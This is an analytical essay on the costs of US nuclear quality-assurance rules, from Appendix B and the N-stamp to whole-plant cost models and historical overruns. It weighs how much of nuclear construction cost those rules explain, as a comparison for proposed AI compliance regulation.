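# Nuclear quality-assurance costs as a warning for AI compliance rules

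## What nuclear quality assurance requires and where the costs arise

In the United States, every part of a nuclear plant that must work to prevent an accident or limit its consequences has to be produced under a documented quality-assurance programme. These "safety-related" parts cost more than ordinary industrial ones. Critics of regulation treat them as a warning for artificial intelligence, arguing that rules built on procedures and records could make AI more expensive without making it much safer. This argument concerns only paperwork and the work it documents, whereas the familiar claim that regulation ruined nuclear power also covers licensing delays, radiation limits and design changes during construction, among other things. Judging the narrower claim requires some knowledge of what the rules require for a part such as a valve.

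### Appendix B and its 18 criteria

The central rule is Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, adopted it in June 1970. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the reasons for Appendix B in the preamble to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed in July 2026. Plants had grown more complex during the 1960s and the consequences of a failure more severe, and incidents and near misses had shown that formal programmes were needed to prevent errors in design, fabrication and construction.

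According to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, Appendix B applies to activities that affect safety-related equipment. That means designing, buying, making, installing, testing and repairing it. Appendix B usually does not cover the turbine or the office block. The regulation defines quality assurance as the "planned and systematic actions necessary to provide adequate confidence" that a part will perform in service. A sound valve therefore does not meet the definition without evidence that it is sound.

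The NRC requires every quality programme under its two older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, to meet 18 criteria. The first two cover organisation. A company must write its programme down and give its quality staff enough independence to stop work despite cost and schedule pressure. The other 16 fall into five groups.

- **Design control.** Engineers turn the safety function into drawings and specifications, and someone other than the original designer checks them. Design changes go through the same review. Workers follow written instructions and use the current revision of each drawing.
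- **Purchasing.** The purchase order carries the technical and quality requirements. The buyer evaluates the supplier beforehand and checks what arrives, and every part keeps an identity that links it to its papers.
- **Inspection and testing.** Qualified people carry out welding, heat treatment and similar processes to qualified procedures. Inspectors must not be the people who did the work. Instruments need calibration, and rules on handling, storage and status tags belong here too.
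- **Corrective action.** Staff set defective items aside and decide whether to repair, reject or accept them. For a serious problem they must also find the cause and stop it from recurring.
- **Records and audits.** The company keeps evidence of all the above, and auditors with no responsibility for an area check that the programme works there.

Appendix B regulates how people organise and document work, which makes it a clear case of process-heavy compliance. It doesn't set required strengths or acceptable flaw sizes, which come from engineering codes. Commenters have told the NRC that it is prescriptive, unchanged in substance since 1970 and hard to tailor to low-risk work. The first complaint is a little odd, since the text is a few pages of general language and much of the detail a supplier encounters comes from elsewhere.

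### The law, the standard and the stamp

Appendix B legally binds the company that applies for or holds a plant's licence. That company passes the requirements to its suppliers through purchase contracts, and those suppliers pass them on to their own suppliers.

NQA-1, a standard published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), expands the 18 criteria into detailed programme requirements, such as what an audit plan contains, how to qualify an inspector, and which records to keep for the life of the plant. The NRC accepts particular editions as a way of meeting Appendix B. A company may propose another way, but few suppliers want to explain a programme of their own to every customer.

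The N-stamp certifies manufacturers under Section III of ASME's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which covers nuclear pressure components (vessels, pumps, valves, piping) and related items such as their supports. To get it, a manufacturer writes a quality manual and signs a contract with an outside inspection agency. An ASME survey team then visits to check whether the shop follows the manual. The certificate lasts three years, after which ASME surveys the shop again.

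Not every safety-related part needs an N-stamp. Relays, cables and motors, for example, hold no reactor pressure, so Section III does not cover them. Instead, the maker or a test laboratory has to show that the equipment will still work after years of ageing and then through the heat, steam, radiation or shaking of an accident. The usual reference is Standard 323 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which calls safety-related electrical equipment "Class 1E". A motor-operated valve can need both an N-stamp for the valve and accident tests for its motor.

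### One valve, from the melt to the pipe

Suppose a utility orders such a valve for a line that carries emergency cooling water to the reactor. This is a demanding case because the valve body holds pressure, so Section III applies.

Before the order is placed, the valve maker needs its ASME certificate and the buyer must check that the maker's quality programme works in practice. The buyer's auditors visit the factory and follow a few jobs through the shop before adding the firm to an approved-supplier list. US utilities generally repeat this about every three years and share audits through a joint body, the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation. Both costs arise once per supplier and then recur, regardless of how many nuclear valves the firm sells.

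Next, a mill melts one batch of steel (a "heat") and a forge shapes it into valve bodies. A laboratory measures the steel's chemistry and breaks test bars to find its strength and toughness, and the mill or forge signs the results in a certified material test report. Ordinary industrial valves often come with a mill certificate as well, but a mill supplying steel for nuclear valves also needs an accepted quality programme of its own, and many mills do not have one. Testing a heat costs about the same for one valve body as for fifty, so this cost is incurred roughly once per order.

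From here on, the heat number must stay with the metal. When a machinist cuts a forging, someone copies the number onto each piece before the pieces separate, and the shop's routing sheet records the transfer. Every part needs this step, which takes minutes but is hard to do afterwards.

Welding adds costs for qualification and record-keeping. A welding engineer writes a procedure and makes a trial weld, which a laboratory tests to destruction. Each welder must also pass a test, and must requalify after six months away from the process. The supplier pays for qualification once per procedure and per welder and can use the results on many orders. Record-keeping adds a cost for every part. The shop numbers every weld on a drawing called a weld map, and records who made each weld, which procedure and batch of filler metal they used, and who examined it.

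Examiners next check the valve for flaws without cutting it open, using X-rays or ultrasound for the inside of the metal and dye or magnetic particles for the surface. Certifying the examiners is a cost per supplier, but the examination and the water-pressure test that follows are costs per valve.

An authorised nuclear inspector, who works for an outside agency, often an insurer, monitors the work throughout at the manufacturer's expense. The inspector marks "hold points" on the routing sheet, and work stops at each one until he or she has witnessed the step or reviewed its record. The agency's contract is a cost per supplier, while the inspector's hours and the time a half-finished part waits for a signature are costs per part.

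The manufacturer's quality staff then assemble a data package containing material reports, weld records, examination and pressure test results, and a data report that both the manufacturer and the inspector sign. An engineer for the buyer reads the package. Each order has one package, with separate pages for each serial number.

At the plant, a receiving inspector compares the valve with the order and the package, checks it for damage and tags it as accepted. This work is repeated for each delivery and, to some extent, for each part. Finally, pipefitters weld the valve into the line, and these welds need their own procedures, qualified welders, map numbers and examinations.

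The extra cost of one part is then roughly

*S/N + O/n + p*

where *S* is what the supplier spends to get and keep its nuclear qualifications, *N* the number of nuclear parts it sells in that time, *O* the fixed cost of an order, *n* the number of parts in the order and *p* the extra work on each part. Invented figures show how much volume matters. If *S* is $600,000 over three years, a firm that sells 30 nuclear valves must recover $20,000 on each. A firm that sells 3,000 must recover $200. The rule is the same in both cases.

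### Effects on who supplies, and when

Under that formula, US nuclear suppliers mostly face high costs. A plant needs a few valves of each type when it is built and then replacements one or two at a time, so *n* is small. Few plants are under construction, so *N* is small as well. For a general valve maker, nuclear work would be a small share of sales but would require separate procedures and outside audits. A company that sells safety-related parts must also report defects under another NRC regulation, Part 21, and responsible officers who knowingly fail to do so are subject to civil penalties. Many firms decide the work isn't worth it. Those that remain face less competition and can take longer to deliver.

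One complaint the NRC lists is that many suppliers, especially outside the nuclear industry, do not know Appendix B, which makes buying harder for plant owners. Another is that the appendix is specific to the United States and does not match international standards. So a foreign manufacturer with a good nuclear programme at home may have to build a second one.

Even an established nuclear manufacturer may have to qualify again for a new customer's design. In November 2026, the reactor vendor Westinghouse and BWXT Canada, which already makes heavy components for Canadian reactors, agreed to qualify BWXT to manufacture key components for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor (World Nuclear News, *Westinghouse to qualify BWXT for AP1000 component manufacture*, 2026). Such qualification can involve proving that a factory is able to make the component, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole cost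 to paperwork.

Missing records also add costs. Appendix B requires documentary evidence of conformity at the plant site before anyone installs or uses a purchased part. If a valve passes every test but arrives without the material report for its bolts, staff must tag it and set it aside. They may find the report, cut a sample and test it again, or write an engineering justification for using the bolts as they are. Failing that, they order new ones. This takes some hours of work in a warehouse, but on a construction site where a crew is waiting to close up a pipe, the delay can cost far more than the valve.

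It is easy to make this sound sillier than it is. A receiving inspector cannot see whether steel had the right heat treatment, and counterfeit and fraudulently marked parts did turn up in US plants in the 1980s. For properties of that kind the record is often the only evidence short of destroying the part. But the same rule catches the lost page and the forged certificate alike, and somebody has to spend time finding out which it is. (Whether certified suppliers actually deliver better work is a separate question with its own evidence.)

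### Dedication and grading

Two established ways to ease the burden are to change how parts get approved and to require approval for fewer parts.

Commercial-grade dedication lets a plant use an ordinary industrial part in a safety-related role. An engineer first identifies what the part must do in an accident and the "critical characteristics" it needs to do it. For a relay, these might be the voltage at which it switches, the current its contacts can carry and its resistance to shaking. The dedicating company then verifies these characteristics by one or more of four methods: it tests the parts itself, surveys the manufacturer's controls over them, watches the manufacture, or relies on a documented record of good performance. If the part passes, it counts under Part 21 as equivalent to one made under an Appendix B programme.

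The plant owner or a specialist firm does the work under its own Appendix B programme, so the relay's maker need not change anything or even know about it. The engineering evaluation is a one-time cost for each type of part, while the acceptance tests are a cost for each batch or item. This approach works well for parts with a large ordinary market and a few measurable properties. It works less well when tests of the finished part don't reveal the property that matters, and it does not by itself turn an ordinary valve body into an N-stamped one.

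Grading exists because "safety-related" is a crude label. The category is based on analyses of a fixed set of accidents, and risk models later showed that some equipment in it hardly affects the chance of a serious accident, while some equipment outside it affects that chance a lot. 10 CFR 50.69, which the NRC adopted in 2004, lets plant owners re-sort their equipment using a probabilistic risk model and a panel of experts.

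| | High safety significance | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | Appendix B applies in full | Appendix B no longer applies; the owner must have "reasonable confidence" that the part will work |
| **Not safety-related** | The owner must make sure that the part can do what the risk model assumes | Ordinary industrial treatment |

The savings come from the top right-hand box, where the owner can buy ordinary parts without dedicating them. Before buying any of these cheaper parts, the owner needs a good risk model, many hours of the panel's time and an NRC licence amendment. The rule is voluntary, and an owner with few replacements ahead has little reason to adopt it.

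### The rules in December 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC had nine months to propose rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish them. In March the agency said it was on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

The largest completed piece is Part 53, a third licensing route beside Parts 50 and 52. The NRC (2026) issued it on 25 March, and it took effect on 29 April, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Part 53 extends grading to new designs. Developers can build items that don't need "special treatment" to ordinary commercial grade, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Part 53 did not replace Appendix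 B for safety-related equipment. As of August 2026, *Appendix B to Part 50* in the Code of Federal Regulations names Part 53 applicants alongside the older kinds of applicant.

On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a package of changes that includes Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to the quality-assurance requirements in Appendix B. The proposal is not yet final. Appendix T would have 11 criteria instead of Appendix B's 18, plus requirements for software. It draws on ISO 19443, an international standard that adapts the ISO 9001 quality management system to nuclear suppliers. The NRC says Appendix T may remove the need for the agency to oversee suppliers under an approved Appendix T programme.

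Only some applicants could use Appendix T in place of Appendix B. The plant must repeat a design that has already been built and operated, and it may not differ from the reference plant in ways that change how its equipment is classified, designed or made. The application must also include the working procedures. Another AP1000 therefore appears eligible, while a first small reactor of a new design is not. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged Appendix T an adequate substitute for Appendix B but questioned this restriction (*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, 2026). A supplier serving both the first plant of a design and later ones might have to run several quality programmes, which would add to the costs the reform is meant to cut.

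It is hard to tell how much lighter Appendix T would be than Appendix B. NRC staff told the ACRS that Appendix T supports every attribute of quality in Appendix B, and it still requires written processes, records, supplier evaluation and independent assessment. It would also be stricter in one respect, because a company would need NRC approval before any change to its quality management system, while Appendix B allows changes without prior approval if they do not weaken the company's commitments. The more likely gains are from letting owners match the effort to the risk and opening the market to firms that already work to ISO standards.

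According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected a final version to reach the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and applicants who do not use Appendix T would stay under Appendix B. In late October the agency finished a different rule under the order, which lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor programmes (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). No final Appendix T had appeared by late November, so a company making a safety-related valve in December 2026 still works to the 18 Appendix B criteria from 1970.

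## How large the extra cost is, for a part and for a whole plant

A pump or valve made under these rules costs roughly two to three times as much as an ordinary industrial one. For a whole plant, the increase is much smaller, at about 13% of the ordinary cost in one detailed model, or 17% with financing. This is because most of what an owner pays for, from the turbine to the interest on the loans, is not a nuclear-grade part. The figures are less certain than they look, since nearly all of them come from cost estimators' rules of thumb or from models built on those rules of thumb.

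### Single parts

The multiple for pumps and valves comes from *Preliminary Cost Information for Nuclear Components* (Cadwallader, 2011), a set of slides for a meeting of fusion researchers. Cadwallader worked at Idaho National Laboratory, the US government's main nuclear research centre, and collected the figures from its cost estimators. They estimated that mechanical parts with an N-stamp cost two to three times as much as commercial ones. They attributed the difference mostly to the steps a valve goes through on its way to the plant, but also to the customer often testing the material again and comparing the results with the supplier's report.

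For Class 1E electrical equipment, the estimators gave "less than 2x added cost", which probably means less than double the price. Such equipment comes with a certificate of compliance, which takes less work than material reports, weld examinations and outside inspection. Many makers had stopped offering a nuclear grade. Cadwallader sums up their attitude as "this is our industrial grade component, take it or leave it", and plants had begun fitting industrial parts as their spares ran out. The estimate therefore covers only electrical parts still sold in a nuclear grade.

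The figure of up to ten times for steel is the least useful one here, because it compares alloys made for reactors with the ordinary carbon steel that most industries buy. A chemical company that needed the same alloy would also pay more for it, even without the nuclear paperwork. The test reports and quality assurance account for some of the gap, but Cadwallader doesn't say how much.

A better comparison would use two products that do nearly the same job. *Use of commercial-grade items in nuclear facilities* (Raitanen, 2017) compares the specification for a shut-off valve in Safety Class 3, the lowest of Finland's three nuclear safety classes, with the one that the valve maker Metso Flow Control used for oil and gas customers. Several requirements were identical or similar, and the structural design and most factory tests could follow the same standards. The nuclear valve needed a different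 scope of inspection and had to tolerate earthquakes and radiation. Extra inspection is the kind of cost that critics of paperwork have in mind, but earthquake tolerance requires a different product.

The Finnish work gives no price ratio. Valmet's *Commercial-grade valves in nuclear facilities*, a summary of Raitanen's thesis by the company that now owns the valve business, says only that the nuclear versions are more expensive. Raitanen also tried to compare how often the two kinds of valve fail, but the two industries compile failure rates differently and the manufacturer would not release its original data. Finland's nuclear operators think their industry makes too little use of equipment from other industries, whose quality has risen over the past decades, according to Finnish Energy's *Development of the licensing and qualification processes for the systems and equipment* (2023).

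Figures for purchases under 10 CFR 50.69, the rule that lets owners apply lighter requirements to low-risk equipment, are closer to real prices. Gasque (2025), in *10 CFR 50.69 RMS Implementation Case Study*, lists savings identified by two US utilities. Xcel Energy expects to save $150,000 on each containment spray pump motor. The Tennessee Valley Authority's figures are $900,000 for each control-room chiller and $9 million for a system of radiation monitors. Gasque gives no original prices, so the savings can't be converted into multiples. A note beside the last figure mentions a 15% saving. If that is a share of the safety-related price, the monitors would have cost about $60 million, and the markup on the ordinary price would be only 18%. The note is too unclear to rely on, but it raises the possibility that complex electronic systems carry a much smaller premium than valves.

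Owners don't always get the full saving. In Gasque's main case, a utility moved its radiation monitors into a category with lighter requirements, but the supplier still had to deliver the software quality documents required for safety-related equipment. The utility had written its specification before the industry issued guidance that lets owners omit those documents.

In November 1997 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, to apply lighter quality assurance to safety-related parts that mattered little for risk. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69*, the savings were smaller than expected because a replacement part still had to satisfy the ASME code and the rules on earthquakes and accident conditions. The plant asked for a much wider exemption in 1999 and received it in August 2001.

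If lighter quality assurance alone had removed most of the premium, South Texas would have had little reason to ask for further relief. Some of the extra cost in the "two to three times" figure therefore pays for meeting engineering codes and running physical tests rather than for paperwork, but nobody has published a breakdown showing how much.

### Steel and concrete

*A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers* (Dawson and Sabharwall, 2017) takes its prices and installation times for bulk materials from guidelines that an international group of reactor economists issued in 2007. The cost of a tonne of installed steel is its price plus the labour cost, which is the hours needed to install it multiplied by the hourly wage.

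Nuclear-grade structural steel costs $4,446.70 for material plus 58.06 hours of labour at $44.02 an hour, or about $7,003. The calculation uses the same wage for ordinary steel, which costs $2,008.07 for material plus 13.06 hours of labour, or about $2,583. Material accounts for 55% of the $4,420 difference, and the 45 extra hours of labour account for the rest.

| Installed cost | Nuclear grade | Ordinary grade | Multiple |
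|---|---|---|---|
| Structural steel, per tonne | $7,003 | $2,583 | 2.7 |
| Concrete in foundations, per cubic metre | $862 | $497 | 1.7 |
| Concrete above the foundations, per cubic metre | $1,134 | $816 | 1.4 |

Concrete above the foundations has the lowest multiple because it is slow to place in any building. Ordinary crews need almost 14 hours per cubic metre for it, compared with fewer than six for a foundation, so the nuclear requirements add proportionally less.

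The multiples are smaller again for a whole plant, because much of its steel and concrete is ordinary. Dawson and Sabharwall use the quantities in a typical 1,000-megawatt pressurised water reactor, the most common type. It contains 32,731 tonnes of carbon steel, including 13,364 in the "nuclear island", the reactor building and the other buildings with nuclear equipment. At an extra $4,420 per tonne, the steel in the nuclear island adds $59 million, or $59 per kilowatt of capacity. That is 41% of the plant's steel cost, or a markup of about 70% on the ordinary cost. For concrete, the extra cost is $15 per kilowatt, which is 23% of the concrete cost, or a markup of about 30%.

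The premiums on steel and concrete total $74 per kilowatt. Idaho National Laboratory's *Literature Review of Adv Reactor Cost Estimates* (2024) gives $6,000 per kilowatt as a middle estimate of the overnight cost of an advanced reactor. The two premiums would be about 1% of that, or slightly more after correcting for inflation since 2007.

This 1% leaves out the reactor vessel, valves, pumps, pipes and cables, where the paperwork is heavier, so it does not measure the full cost of nuclear quality assurance. Steel and concrete together cost only $207 per kilowatt in the calculation, so even getting them free would hardly change the price of the plant. The figure may also count reinforcing bars twice, which would make it too high, because the concrete price already includes them and the steel total seems to as well.

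The price gap for concrete appears to have been stable. Matthew Wald, in a 2025 article for the *Breakthrough Journal*, cites a 2022 analysis in which nuclear concrete cost $527 per cubic metre and ordinary concrete $352, a ratio of 1.5, the same as in the 2007 guidelines. Part of the extra money pays for a more exact mixture of water and cement, which prevents cracks. Nuclear structures also contain much denser reinforcement, but Dawson and Sabharwall assume the same amount in both grades. Their premium rightly excludes the difference, which is a matter of design.

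A plant can cut costs by using less nuclear-grade material. TerraPower's Natrium plant in Wyoming stores its reactor's heat in a tank of molten salt, so the turbine and generator can stand apart from the reactor. TerraPower can build that part of the plant with concrete made to normal industrial standards. Wald reports that the NRC agreed in May 2025 to exempt the electricity-generating half of the plant from its rules, because a fault there cannot upset the reactor in the way it could at a conventional plant. The saving comes from the plant's design, not from any change to the requirements for nuclear concrete.

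### The whole plant

Equipment and buildings that have to be nuclear grade account for less than half of a plant's cost. In the estimates that Idaho National Laboratory compiled, structures and reactor equipment make up about 23% of the overnight cost of a pressurised water reactor. The rest includes the turbine, electrical equipment, engineering, site management and the owner's own costs. If everything in that 23% cost twice its ordinary price, removing the premium would cut the overnight cost by only 11 or 12%, before any savings elsewhere. This estimate is rough because some electrical equipment is safety-related and some structures are not.

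Prosser, Graham and colleagues (2024), in *First-Principles Cost Estimation of a Sodium Fast Reactor Nuclear Plant*, did the calculation in much more detail. Their plant has four 311-megawatt reactors cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. They first estimated what each main part would cost to make in an ordinary factory, based on the materials and steps such as cutting and welding. For buildings they used a commercial database of construction prices.

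They then applied markups to everything that has to be nuclear grade. The largest are on materials and labour, with smaller ones for subcontractors' overheads and security screening. Finally, they ran the estimate again without the markups, keeping the design, the alloys and the sizes of the parts the same. This avoids the problem with Cadwallader's steel figure and makes the model the closest thing available to a test of the narrow claim.

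| Cost per reactor, in millions of 2023 dollars | With nuclear markups | Without | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures | 67 | 34 | 1.96 |
| Reactor system | 143 | 106 | 1.35 |
| All direct costs | 620 | 536 | 1.16 |
| Indirect costs (site facilities, design, management) | 349 | 264 | 1.32 |
| Overnight cost | 1,476 | 1,303 | 1.13 |
| Financing | 283 | 204 | 1.38 |
| Total capital cost | 1,759 | 1,508 | 1.17 |

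The overnight cost also includes items that the markups do not apply to, such as land, licensing and the first load of fuel. Removing the markups lowers total capital cost by $808 per kilowatt, from $5,659 to $4,851. Prosser and colleagues call this a 15% reduction, though it is closer to 14% of the nuclear cost. The same $808 is a 17% markup on the ordinary cost.

Only $225 of the $808 comes from the structures and the reactor system. The markups on these two items alone would add about 5% to the overnight cost of the ordinary plant. Most of the rest arises because the model calculates much of the spending on site facilities and design from the direct costs. When the reactor building gets cheaper in the model, so do the cranes, temporary offices and tools around it, which save $48 million per reactor, more than the reactor system does. Some of this is reasonable, since stricter work needs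 more supervision. But a site needs cranes whether or not the builder keeps weld maps, so a real project might save less.

Financing adds another $253 per kilowatt to the difference. The ordinary version of the plant has a 28% lower financing cost but only a 12% lower overnight cost, so it must also have better financing terms or a shorter loan. Prosser and colleagues list financing among the differences between nuclear and ordinary projects. Including it is reasonable when estimating what it costs to be nuclear, but lenders also worry about lawsuits, politics and late completion. The 13% markup on overnight cost is therefore a better estimate for quality assurance alone, though it may still be too high because of the knock-on effects.

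The baseline in the same model is a plant somewhere between the first of its design and a routine copy. With all the nuclear markups included, a routine copy costs about 20% less than the baseline plant, which is slightly less than the baseline plant would cost without markups.

### The labour multiplier

Prosser and colleagues give two different values for their model's most important input, the increase in labour rates for nuclear work. They multiply the rates by 1.3 in their description of the method, but add 130% in their table of assumptions, which means multiplying by 2.3. A later passage on ways to cut costs also gives 130%.

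They almost certainly used the higher value. Their data come from Stewart's 2022 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Capital cost evaluation of advanced reactor designs under uncertainty and risk*, which reports average multipliers of 1.5 for materials and 2.3 for labour. The individual labour multipliers are also too high to average 1.3. Labour on most structural work costs about 1.2 times the ordinary amount, but the multiplier is 4.2 for structural steel, about 2.6 for piping and 2.15 for electrical work.

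The results also fit only the higher value. Structures cost almost twice as much with the markups as without them. If labour cost 1.3 times as much and materials 1.5 times, any mix of the two would raise the price by at most 50%, and the other markups are too small to make up the difference. Anyone who reused the 1.3 from the text would get a much smaller premium and wrongly conclude that the published 15% was inflated.

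### How good the evidence is

Stewart's multipliers come from a 1993 report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another US government research centre, rather than from recent projects. The 2024 whole-plant estimate therefore relies on cost guidance from a time when the United States had almost stopped building reactors.

The calculation for steel and concrete probably isn't independent confirmation either. In the 2007 guidelines, nuclear structural steel takes 4.4 times as many hours to install as ordinary steel, and the highest multiplier in Stewart's data is also 4.4. The two figures seem to come from the same source, which would partly explain why two of the main estimates agree.

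Newer evidence on wages is thin. Stewart illustrates the labour premium with a nuclear-qualified welder who earns 81% more than a standard one. According to a footnote by Prosser and colleagues, this figure comes from two average salaries on the job site ZipRecruiter in January 2022, $36,884 for the standard welder and $66,978 for the nuclear one. The comparison does not adjust for experience or location, and Prosser and colleagues presume that the nuclear welder is more skilled.

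None of these estimates rests on matched invoices for the same valve from the same factory, in the same quantity, with and without the nuclear requirements. Cadwallader complained in 2011 that cost data were hard to find and that published totals often didn't show whether installation was included. Suppliers have little reason to publish such prices, and even if they did, an order for two nuclear valves would differ from an order for two hundred ordinary ones. Prosser and colleagues count low purchase volumes and the shortage of certified workers among the reasons for the markups. A multiplier based on past prices therefore includes both the cost of the rules and the cost of a small market.

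The multipliers may overstate the cost of paperwork, because extra hours per tonne can also reflect crowded, heavily built structures that would be slow to assemble under any rules. But Stewart and the comparison by Prosser and colleagues both exclude rework and delay, which understates the cost. The 13%, for example, doesn't include the cost of a missing document that stops a crew for a week.

The model may also include too little nuclear-grade work. Structures and the reactor system make up only 14% of its overnight cost, compared with 35% for a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho National Laboratory's compilation. Prosser and colleagues also compared their estimate with an older one for a pressurised water reactor, in which structures cost over $300 per kilowatt more. If the real cost of structures is closer to the older figure, the same markups would add more dollars.

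The most recent modelling on regulation and plant costs, Heikkilä's *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules* (2025), addresses a broader question. It compares related designs under different national rules, using a cost tool that Stewart helped to develop. The APR1000, a Korean reactor adapted for Europe, costs clearly more per kilowatt than the larger APR1400. Much of the gap comes from two additions for European requirements: a second containment building and a core catcher to hold molten fuel after an accident. The European-designed EPR costs far more at Hinkley Point in Britain than at Taishan in China, largely because British labour and materials are more expensive. Heikkilä's results are evidence that regulation can raise costs by changing what gets built, but they provide little information about the cost of documenting it.

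## What else made nuclear plants expensive, and whether certification secures quality

US nuclear plants begun in the late 1970s cost about nine times as much per kilowatt, after adjusting for inflation, as those begun ten years earlier, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Nuclear-grade markups that add 13% to a plant's overnight cost explain very little of that rise. But the model behind the 13% estimate leaves out rework and delay, which some people in the industry think account for most of the damage the quality rules do.

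### The case against the fabrication rules

In *How Can Nuclear Construction Costs Be Reduced?*, a post on the American Nuclear Society's blog, nuclear engineer Hopf (2013) ranks the quality rules for making safety-related parts above every other cause of high costs. He argues that the rules add more than paperwork costs, because few firms qualify to make nuclear-grade parts and builders bid against each other for scarce capacity. Costs overran the first estimates even though, he says, the reactor design was fully understood by then, so he rules out the design as the cause. He also cites press reports on late projects, which most often mentioned trouble with nuclear-grade fabrication, and Chinese builders, who were building the same reactors at a fraction of the cost.

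Hopf says that this is a personal view and that his figure for component prices, "several times" the ordinary price, is anecdotal. His point about design is wrong for the plants he had in mind, the AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina. According to IFP, Westinghouse had to change the containment building in 2009 to withstand an aircraft strike, seven years after applying for approval of the design. The compact layout also made some equipment difficult or impossible to install, which forced frequent redesign. The comparison with China doesn't isolate the effect of quality assurance, since China has its own nuclear quality rules and also differs in wages, experience and much else.

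Hopf's main example is the concrete base under a Vogtle reactor, where the reinforcing steel differed slightly from the approved design. The NRC eventually agreed that the difference was harmless, but the project lost months. Licensing caused much of that delay. Under the one-step licence that the United States introduced in the 1990s, the regulator approves a complete design in advance, and any departure from it needs several extra levels of approval. Reducing suppliers' paperwork would probably not have shortened the delay.

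IFP focuses on labour. From 1976 to 1988, the labour cost of building a plant rose by 18.7% a year and the cost of materials by 7.7%, while general inflation ran at 5.5%. Over those twelve years, the labour cost grew to nearly eight times its starting level and the cost of materials to about two and a half times. More than half of the labour cost was for professionals such as engineers, supervisors and quality-control inspectors.

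A growing number of inspectors would produce figures like these, but so would a growing number of engineers redesigning pipe supports to survive earthquakes, and IFP does not separate the two. Its main explanation is that the rules kept changing. The number of NRC regulatory guides rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. IFP also quotes an expert who considers quality assurance the prime cause of high costs, but the quotation comes from Hopf's post, so it is not a second source.

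The US Navy's experience does not fit Hopf's argument well. The Navy runs an extremely thorough quality programme for its reactors, yet its shipbuilders cut the cost of a Virginia-class submarine from about $2.8 billion for the first boat to less than $2 billion in 2004 dollars. IFP credits simpler design, more automation and requirements that the Navy froze early. Nuclear ships still cost more than conventional ones, but strict quality assurance evidently does not prevent builders from learning to build them for less.

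### What the cost records show

In the most detailed historical work, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) plotted the overnight cost of 107 US plants against the capacity already built. They found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Costs also rose within all four standard designs that had enough plants to judge, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

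They then compared cost estimates for one type of Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987, using a government database that splits the cost into 61 accounts. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase, mainly design-office engineering, site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. These indirect costs include on-site quality staff, but also schedulers and buyers. In 1988 the database's compilers listed inflexible quality-assurance requirements among the reasons for the rise, along with new safety rules, constantly changing designs, rework and low morale.

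Eash-Gates and colleagues could analyse the containment building in more detail. They modelled its cost from the amount of steel and concrete, their prices and how fast crews installed them. Between 1976 and 1987 the design stayed the same, but crews installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour of work. Between 1987 and 2017 the biggest factor was a new design with a steel shell five times as thick.

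Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the building's cost increase to safety staff interrupting construction. IFP misreads this as the share of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988 that regulation caused. The 30% refers to the materials and labour in one building from 1976 to 2017, and these made up only 3 or 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. It also doesn't measure the effect of quality assurance, because it includes the effect of NRC inspectors on site and leaves out some of the slowdown from companies' new quality programmes, which they count under research and development. The split also depends on their engineering judgement, because the records give installation rates but not the reasons for them.

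The fall in productivity itself is well documented. Across US construction, the rate at which workers installed materials fell by about 14% over the period, and in nuclear construction it fell five to six times as fast. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Those guidelines include the 2007 ones used to estimate the premiums for nuclear-grade steel and concrete, so the premiums are based on far fewer hours of work than crews needed.

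A survey of craft workers at 11 US nuclear projects, published in 1980, gives some idea of how they spent their hours. The figures below are from *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), except the rework figure, which is from IFP.

| Reason for lost time | Hours per worker per week |
|---|---|
| Waiting for materials | 6.80 |
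| Redoing work | 5.75 |
| Overcrowded work areas | 4.62 |
| Waiting for tools | 4.28 |
| Conflicts with other crews | 3.54 |
| Waiting for inspection | 2.61 |
| Waiting for instructions | 2.27 |

The total is about 30 hours, three quarters of a 40-hour week. Waiting for inspectors took up less than 7% of the week, so abolishing inspection would have saved far less time than getting materials and tools to the right place. However, other rows may include some time lost to quality assurance, since materials can be late because a certificate is missing, and some rework follows a failed inspection.

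### Good and bad projects under the same rules

Forsyth and colleagues compared two cost models of the same 1,144-megawatt plant entering service in 1987. One represents the small group of US projects with the lowest costs, and the other represents the median project. The first has an overnight cost of $1.456 billion and takes 72 months, while the second has an overnight cost of $2.529 billion and takes 98 months. The median plant cost 74% more than a well-run one under the same Appendix B quality rules, a gap several times larger than the 13% markup.

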